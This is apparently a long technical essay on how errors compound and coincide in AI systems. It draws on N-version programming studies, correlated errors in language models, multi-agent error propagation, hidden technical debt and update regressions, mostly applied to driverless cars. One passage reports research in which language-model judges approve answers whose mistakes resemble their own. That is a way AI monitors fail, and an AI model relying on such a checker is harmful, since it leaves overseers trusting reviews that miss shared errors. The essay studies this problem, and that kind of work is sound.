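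A single repair rate is a crude summary because agents respond differently to different errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured each agent's response separately. They ran the same task with and without an inserted error, then compared how much the agent's input changed with how much its output changed. In the simplest version, each agent gets one number. An agent at 0.5 halves the change and an agent at 1.5 increases it by half, so the two in sequence pass on 75% of it. The full method gives each agent a matrix instead, because a factual error going in may come out as a different kind of error. It then combines the matrices along every route through the team.

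The combined measurements predicted well which setups would be most sensitive to errors. Their average rank correlation with the measured response was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the inserted error directly to the final output. They predicted the size of the response only slightly better than the direct method, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25. The predictions are of how much the content changes, not the probability of failure. Another language model judged those changes, which adds some uncertainty.

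Errors did much more damage when they reached every agent. When all the agents received the same false information, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the language model. When only one agent received it, the others could often compensate, and accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose which agent to repair. Disabling some of the agents' functions cut accuracy from 0.32 to about 0.17, and restoring the one agent their method picked out raised it to 0.31.

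These results apply only partly to pipelines of narrow models. The agents are mostly copies of one general model, so they can all read and check any message, which a lane detector can't do, but they also tend to accept the same false claims. The agent studies don't show whether a narrow model would have a lower repair rate because it can interpret less of what it receives, or a higher one because it has different training and sensors.

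### When one model acts again and again

A single driving network with no interfaces between modules still forms a chain, because its output at one moment affects its input at the next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from a position that the human drivers in its training data seldom occupied. The network is more likely to make a mistake there, which can take the car even further from the positions those drivers usually occupied.

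Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for a model that learns by copying an expert. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached, and the drive has T steps. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, one at the second step spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

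ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the number of steps. With ε at one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the limit is about 5 bad steps. With 200 steps it is about 20. If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The remedy is to train the model on the situations its own mistakes lead to. In DAgger, a procedure Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, the model drives, an expert labels the right action for each situation it gets into, and the model trains on these examples along with the old ones. After several rounds, the training data include positions too far left and show how to get back from them. The bound becomes roughly u × ε × T, where u is the most bad steps one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If recovery takes five steps, a 100-step drive has about 0.5 bad steps instead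 of 5, and doubling its length only doubles that number.

The repair-rate formula gives nearly the same answer if its stages are steps in time. If a mistake lasts five steps on average, the repair rate is 20% per step. With e at one in 1,000, the error rate levels off at about 0.5%, or one bad step in 200. Correction during training therefore keeps errors from building up in a single network, as a good later module does in a pipeline.

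A pipeline faces both kinds of compounding because it runs all its stages at every step. Its control module often recovers well from errors, because an ordinary steering controller measures how far the car is from the planned path and steers back towards it. But this corrects only departures from the plan, so if the plan rests on a wrong forecast, as in Tempe, the controller will still follow it.

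## Do separate models fail at the same time?

A second detector helps only if it works on inputs where the first fails. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 will both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million if their failures are independent, but one time in 1,000 if they always fail together. Knowing each detector's miss rate exactly is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

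### Why separate development isn't enough

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that the mistakes can coincide even if the teams work in isolation.

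Their model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a team might have written. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. For learned models, it is the share of the models a given training process could produce that would fail on x. On any one input, two separately built versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

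P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Engineers who multiply the two models' failure rates get the squared mean. The true probability that both models fail on the same input is the squared mean plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, so it is higher unless every input is equally hard.

The earlier example of two detectors in fog fits this model. Each detector fails one time in ten on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so the mean difficulty is 0.001 and its square is 0.000001. The variance is 0.000099. Adding the two gives 0.0001, which matches the earlier figure of one joint failure in 10,000. When one detector fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, on which the other detector also fails one time in ten.

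Majority voting also helps less when some inputs are harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails about once in 5,000 demands. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would cut that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. With varying difficulty, it cuts the rate by about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five. On inputs that most versions get wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of possible versions get an input wrong, a majority vote among three versions is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 is wrong about 83% of the time.

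Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the original model becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose a camera detector misses one pedestrian in ten in fog, and a radar detector misses one in ten beside metal barriers. Each condition occurs in 1% of scenes, and neither detector misses anyone elsewhere. If the two conditions never coincide, the detectors never miss the same pedestrian, which is better than if they failed independently. If a tenth of the foggy scenes also have barriers, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000.

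There is little evidence that separate programs in real systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive in the set from the best-known experiment on the subject, and negative only in the set from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

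### Twenty-seven versions of one program

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one in 1,000 inputs.

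At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Several tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

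Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

The same data also show that redundancy helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a vote among three versions failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Reliability also varied a lot, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

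### Several versions or one good one

A team that can afford three versions could instead spend the money on making one version better. Hatton (1997) compared these options in *N-version design versus one good version* and concluded that several versions are more reliable and, in the long run, cost-effective, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but argued that a voting system of three ordinary-quality versions is still more reliable than one state-of-the-art version. He expected this advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

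Littlewood and colleagues disputed that last prediction. They removed the worst versions from Knight and Leveson's data one by one, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold. In another experiment, which tested 20 versions under six conditions, better versions tended to gain less from voting. Voting only halved the failure rate where single versions failed 38 times in a million, but cut it 64-fold where they failed about 6,400 times in a million. Redundancy was worth having in all six conditions, but the failure rates of single versions were a poor predictor of how much it would help. Hatton's conclusion is therefore safer as a general tendency than as a rule for a particular project.

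Keeping teams apart can also make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements, which can cause every version to fail at once. Airbus used separately developed software in the flight controls of its A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch such mistakes.

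Language models have since made extra versions of a program easier to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments in generating many versions from one specification. If one language model writes them all, however, they come from a single process, which is the case Eckhardt and Lee analysed.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

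Separately trained language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

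These percentages cover only cases where both models have failed, so they don't measure how often that happens. They matter most for voting, because two identical wrong answers outvote a correct third model, while two different wrong answers at least reveal a problem.

To measure how often models fail together, researchers can use error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

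Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If two such models instead agree 91% of the time, halfway between 82% and 100%, k is 0.5, and both fail on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probabilities that models give each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which suggests that similarities in how developers build the models play a part.

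Models that share mistakes are also worse at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers. The judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. A learned checker in a car could similarly approve errors it would have made itself.

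*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because each error is the gap between a forecast and what actually happened. If three forecasters all sensibly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated even though none has made a mistake.

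### How many agents is a team worth?

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, converted correlation into an effective team size. If the answers of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the team provides as much independent evidence as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

separate agents. With ρ at 0.1, 30 agents are worth about 7.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 10.

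The teams tested consisted mostly of small open models. After debating, 30 copies of one model were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.8 independent agents, depending on the task. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before exchanging any messages. On mathematical word problems, debate caused much of the loss of independence. Thirty agents that only reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about 6 independent agents, compared with 1.8 for those that debated.

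Changing how the agents communicated did not remove the limit. Mixing three model families raised it from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics.

The low effective team size means that agreement among 30 copies is hardly better evidence than one copy's answer. It is not necessarily a sign of danger, because agents also agree when they are all correct, and thirty agents that never made a mistake would count as one. In mathematics, reconsidering an answer still raised team accuracy from 10% to between 26% and 28%, but debate added nothing to that gain.

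### Where shared failures come from

Some inputs are hard for any model of a given kind. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is hard for any camera-based detector to pick out. Models that share a sensor can also fail together, since mud on a camera lens can block the view for every model that depends on it, however different their designs.

Shared training data can also make very different models fail alike. The major language models all get much of their training data from the public web. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this as one cause of their similar errors, along with similar architectures and tuning from human feedback. Two driving detectors trained on the same recordings may both fail on an overturned lorry if the recordings contain none. If annotators labelled cargo bicycles inconsistently in those recordings, both detectors learn from the same bad labels.

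Models adapted from the same base model can inherit its weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can also pass on mistakes. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones, which is a sensible way to get good driving from a model that fits in a car, but a smaller model trained this way would be a poor check on the larger one.

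Shared models also link otherwise unrelated systems. If two hospitals use the same model to read scans and it misses a patient's tumour at the first, it may miss it again when the patient goes to the second for another opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that widespread use of AI can create risks that are hard to predict, because AI systems interact with people, institutions and one another.

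Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. They had 20 firms rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so errors don't explain the whole difference, but an applicant whom one model underrated was much less likely to get a fairer ranking from another firm.

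### Testing Mobileye's case for separate channels

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allowed for some dependence in their 2016 theorem through the factor c, which limits how much more likely one failure becomes when another has occurred. For two versions from the same process, Eckhardt and Lee's model gives

c = 1 + variance of θ / (mean of θ)²

In the fog example, c is 100. In Knight and Leveson's data, votes among three versions failed about 34 times as often as independence would predict. The Mobileye paper's example used a c of 1.1.

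Mobileye has also applied this reasoning to complete perception systems, with one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Suppose each channel makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 hours of driving. The table shows how dependence affects both this pair and the theorem's example of three events with a probability of one in a million each:

| c | Theorem's bound for three events | Mean time between joint errors of two channels |
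|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 91 million hours |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 million hours |
| 100 | 10⁻¹² | 1 million hours |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 hours |

When c rises from 1.1 to 1,000, the theorem's bound becomes about 750 million times weaker, reaching one in a billion, which is still very good. At 10,000, the bound is one in a million, no better than for a single event. The two channels have less room for dependence, because they meet Mobileye's target of 10 million hours between failures only if c is 10 or less.

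Different sensors should keep c down, since darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. Heavy snow, however, can degrade both. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in safety systems generally, using different physical principles makes sensor failures less correlated, but that this argument doesn't extend to design faults in the software that interprets the sensors. For example, if neither channel's training data included an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one. Mobileye's claim is a plausible reason to expect fewer joint failures, but it can't support a figure like 10 million hours without a measured value of c.

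### Measuring the overlap

Engineers can't measure c just by comparing the two channels. If both miss a pedestrian, both report an empty road, and the comparison shows no error. Knight and Leveson pointed out that some earlier experiments had this flaw because they treated matching outputs as correct. Knight and Leveson checked outputs against a reference program instead. For driving, the reference could be careful human labelling or later images in which the object is close enough to be unmistakable.

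With such a reference, engineers can collect the camera channel's failures and find the share in which the radar and lidar channel failed at the same time. Dividing that share by the radar and lidar channel's overall failure rate gives c. In the example, a c of at most 10 means that the radar and lidar channel also fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the camera channel's failures. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 camera failures, none of them shared. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, the same as testing the pair directly against the 10-million-hour target. Multiplying the channels' failure rates therefore saves test driving only if engineers have another reason to believe that c is small.

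Testing each kind of condition separately can provide part of that reason. Engineers often divide demands into classes, such as a system's modes of operation, and Littlewood and colleagues use these classes to study how two versions fail together. If engineers know that fog occurs in 1% of scenes and find that each detector misses one pedestrian in ten in fog, they can calculate a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 without waiting for joint failures on ordinary roads. They can also collect the data faster by testing on foggy days. But this method accounts only for differences between the classes. If the detectors fail mainly in the thickest fog, they will still fail together more often than the calculation predicts.

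### Making failures less alike

The causes of shared failures suggest using different sensors, separately collected and labelled data, and unrelated base models. Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system needs only one of its versions to work, and the methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to spread the versions evenly across the methods. For example, if five versions are built with three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This result doesn't apply to majority votes, where using different methods can make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendations.

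Even identical copies can fail at different times if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them occurred only in a precise state that the two machines didn't share. A detector that fails on one camera frame may likewise succeed on the next, but not if it never learned to recognise the object.

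A backup whose failures are unrelated to the main model's can be useful even if it is much less accurate. In the fog example, a second detector of the same kind misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the first one misses. An unrelated detector that missed one in ten of all pedestrians, whatever the weather, would be as good a backup, although on its own it would miss 100 times as many pedestrians. It would also have to raise few enough false alarms that engineers could leave it on.

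## What it costs to connect and update many models

When engineers add a second detector or an unrelated backup, they also have to connect it to the rest of the system and keep it working as the other parts change. In ordinary software, programmers limit this work by building modules that they can change one at a time. Engineers can't reliably change learned models this way, which may be one reason Waymo's early system turned into "modular spaghetti".

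### When splitting a system pays

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a kind of system that divides well, called nearly decomposable. Its parts affect one another much more weakly than the components inside each part do. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in hours, while the rooms take days to do so. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

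The object list in a driving system serves the same purpose as those thermometers. It is a good interface between the detector and the planner unless the planner needs details that the list leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance.

Another of Simon's examples shows how much work a good split can save. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. This works only because turning one dial doesn't change the correct settings of the others. If it did, the clicks would be much less useful.

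*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program into modules. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line to put every word first in turn, and lists the results in alphabetical order. The first design has a module for each step: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. All of them use the same stored text, so changing how the program stores it means changing every module. In the second design, one module stores the text, and the others request parts of it, such as the third character of the second word. The other modules don't depend on how the text is stored, so the same change affects only the module that stores it.

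Parnas argued that programmers should list the design decisions most likely to change and hide each one inside a single module, which he called information hiding. He thought it "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart of the processing steps, but a driving pipeline of detection, prediction, planning and control follows such a flowchart. If engineers add a field for hand gestures to the object list, they have to change the detector that fills the field and every later module that uses it.

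Information hiding is also harder with learned models. Programmers can replace one correct sorting program with another because both give the same output. But two detectors with the same specification make different mistakes, and because of entanglement, a planner can depend on one detector's mistakes even though the interface doesn't describe them.

### When the safeguards cause the accident

More connections can also create new ways to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes two properties that make a system vulnerable. Its interactions are complex if small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated. It is tightly coupled if there is little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. At Three Mile Island, four failures combined, any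 one of which operators could easily have handled alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The A300 monitor that blanked its pilots' displays is a similar case.

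Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the criticism of redundancy but find his conclusion too pessimistic. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify the design or loosen the connections. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits how controllers hand aircraft over, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes.

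A basic driving pipeline is tightly coupled because each stage has only a fraction of a second to run, but its interactions are fairly simple because information flows one way. Monitors, fallbacks and arbiters add more ways for modules to affect each other. Five modules in a chain have four connections, but if any module can affect any other, there are ten pairs to consider, and with ten modules there are 45. This is a reason to use one checker with a narrow job and few inputs rather than several that exchange information, although a checker with its own sensors may be worth the extra connections.

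### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model weighs its inputs against one another, so when one input changes, the best weights for the others may change too. Suppose a detector places cyclists 30 centimetres too far to the right, and the planner has learned to correct for this. If engineers fix the detector without retraining the planner, the planner will still apply its correction and place cyclists 30 centimetres too far to the left.

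Teams can deliberately add one model to correct another. If a detector works poorly in snow, the quickest fix may be a small model that adjusts its output. Later, the team may add a third model to correct the second in sleet. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in a deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

Other dependencies are hard to see. A team working on automatic parking might start using the cyclist detector's output without telling the team that maintains it. Standard tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found few tools that do the same for data. One remedy is to give each user a frozen copy of a model's output and switch to the new version only after testing. This prevents unexpected changes, but someone has to maintain several versions, some of them out of date.

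Redundant models can become entangled in the same way. Improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining mistakes become more similar to the other models' mistakes.

### Which model is to blame?

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested how errors combined in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which couldn't see the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A third model, the reranker, chose the caption that best matched the picture.

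One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image, and all three models contributed to the error. The detector listed the word with a fairly low score, the language model used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker selected that sentence anyway.

To find out which model was most worth improving, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each model's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Other people judged the captions for 1,000 pictures:

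| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
| Detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
| Both kinds of word | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the words for activities made the captions slightly worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Without that word, the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

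The experiment also shows an advantage of modules. People could correct the word lists and captions because these were readable, and all the corrections cost only $1,850. Nobody could correct the intermediate steps of an undivided network this way.

### A better depth model that made detection worse

Retraining the later models so they adapt to the new input doesn't always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving one model can make a later model worse even after the later model is retrained. They call such an update self-defeating.

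They begin by dividing a later model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on a depth model, which estimates distances. The best possible detector would miss 1% of pedestrians. The best one that uses this depth model would miss 3%, so the upstream error is 2 percentage points. The best detector of the type the team has chosen would miss 4%, which adds 1 point of approximation error. The detector the team trained misses 6%, so the estimation error, which comes from limited data and imperfect training, is 2 points.

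An update to the depth model can increase any of these three errors. Upstream error grows if the update improves details the detector doesn't need and worsens ones it does need. Approximation error grows if the new output is more accurate but requires a more complicated rule than the detector can represent. Estimation error grows if the detector could represent the rule but needs more examples to learn it. If the update cuts upstream error to 1 point but raises estimation error to 4 points, the detector misses 7% of pedestrians instead of 6%.

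When a model takes input from two others, their mistakes may cancel out, so if only one of the two is corrected, the other's mistakes are no longer offset. The improved model may also become so similar to the other that it no longer adds any information.

Wu and colleagues then tested a system of the kind a driverless car might use. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. The shift of an object between them, called disparity, gives its distance:

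distance = C / disparity

C is a constant that depends on the camera. If C is 400, in pixels times metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about a quarter of a metre. At 50 metres, the disparity is 8 pixels, and the same error shifts it by about 6 or 7 metres. Training a model to minimise errors in distance therefore gives more weight to faraway objects than training it to minimise errors in disparity, which favours nearby ones.

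The original depth model was of the first kind and its replacement of the second. Wu and colleagues scored both on disparity, and the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then trained two types of car detector and two types of pedestrian detector on each depth model's output. The scores below are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding real objects, placing them accurately and raising few false alarms:

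| Detector | With original depth model | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first type | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second type | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first type | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second type | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, first type, trained only on those nearby | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, second type, trained only on those nearby | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The new depth model reduced disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but increased it from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Both car detectors got worse, probably because most cars in the data were fairly far away, where this upstream error had increased.

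Neither type of pedestrian detector benefited, although both should have, since the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. The first type lost nearly seven points. The second barely changed on this measure, but its score for positions seen from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. Wu and colleagues think this made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance.

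When Wu and colleagues removed pedestrians more than 20 metres away from the training data, both types of detector did better with the replacement depth model. The second type reached its highest score, but the first only recovered to 34.20, about its score with the original depth model and all the training data. A detector trained this way may also be poor at spotting distant pedestrians, which the test didn't measure.

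The study shows that a better score for one module isn't sufficient reason to install it, but it doesn't show that better modules usually make a system worse. The first car detector scored 68.06 with perfectly accurate disparities, so a large enough improvement in the depth model would have helped. The replacement depth model was better only by the chosen measure, and a team that compared errors at different distances would have seen the problem. Joint training might help, but the car and pedestrian detectors would still need different things from the same depth model.

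### Updating one general model

A single general model has no later models that an update could upset, but retraining it can change all its abilities at once. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied the cases that the old version of a model gets right and the new one gets wrong. These are called negative flips. Positive flips are the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

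change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose an old driving model fails in 2,000 of a million test scenes. An update fixes 1,500 of these failures but causes new ones in 500 scenes that the old model handled correctly. The total falls by half, to 1,000, but the overall failure rate doesn't show that 500 of those failures are new.

Flips occur even when the design doesn't change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same structure and training data, differing only in the random numbers that training started from. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images, with no gain in accuracy.

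Recent language models show the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates to openly available models, all of which raised average accuracy. In five updates within the same model family, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems on one programming test, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8% in every update. On a larger test, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems the old ones had solved. The models were fairly small and the programming tests were short, so these rates may not carry over to the largest models or to driving.

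Older changes to a commercial model could be much larger. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. It also notes that a two-percentage-point gain in average accuracy can come from small improvements on all questions or from large gains on some and losses on others.

Narrow models have negative flips too, as the image classifiers show, but updating one directly affects less of the system. If engineers replace only the model that reads road signs, the steering controller still responds to any given input as it did before, even if the planner now sends it different paths. After retraining a general model, they can't assume that any response is unchanged. An update to either design may also need new approval.

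Negative flips can't exceed the new model's total failures, so a very reliable model can have only a few. A new failure is no worse in itself than the old failure it replaces. But a checker, a fallback or a human driver may have adapted to the old model's weak spots, and the new model may fail where nobody is watching for it.

### Reducing negative flips

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to match the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. In one test, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced negative flips to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters, which would be difficult to fit on a car's computer.

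Adding new abilities to a model needs similar care. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers classifiers that learn additional categories, such as a hospital's scan reader learning to recognise another disease. Flips tend to occur near the boundaries between categories, so the method tries to keep the old categories well separated while adding the new ones.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another option, which is to keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a version of this in which the old model handled the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to have flipped. The old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, so of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. No single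 warning sign worked for every task and update. The new model's own confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions but often missed errors in programs. Running both versions also turns a single model back into a system of connected parts, with a module to choose between them.

### Where the connecting code goes

Engineers also have to write "glue code" that connects models, for instance by converting one model's output into the format another expects. A single network needs less glue code while it runs, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that much of it moves into data preparation. Their examples include the code that removes rolling stops from the training recordings and programs that automatically label what was around the car. Those labels can train a network to output detected objects as well as driving commands, so the network's quality depends partly on software that never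 runs in the car.

Mobileye sells the competing design, but Sculley and colleagues described much the same problem at Google years earlier. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. They also warned of "pipeline jungles", in which teams keep adding steps to collect, combine and sample data until errors become hard to find. A modular system doesn't avoid this work, because each of its models needs its own training data. The single network therefore probably saves some connecting code, but less than one would expect from looking only at its running software.

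The code that remains can cause errors that are harder to trace. Suppose the filter for rolling stops deletes every recording in which a car passes a stop sign without halting. It will also delete recordings in which a police officer waves the car through, so the network may never learn to obey the officer. If a rule in the running program made the car stop, engineers could find the rule and change it. Here the error comes from recordings missing from the training data. Once engineers discover this, they have to restore the recordings and retrain the network, which can cause negative flips elsewhere.

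## Which design can be tested and certified?

A system needs new tests after an update, whether engineers retrain a single network or replace one detector in a pipeline. How long the tests take depends on how rare failures must be and what engineers already know about the system's parts.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose a car must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, which is Mobileye's target. To claim this with 95% confidence, engineers have to test for so long that a car that just misses the target would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, give the general formula for the length of the test:

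n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence and R is the probability of getting through one hour, or one mile, without a failure. With C at 0.95 and R at 0.9999999, n is about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to log that many hours. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47 million hours.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the death rate on American roads, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars do at least as well takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

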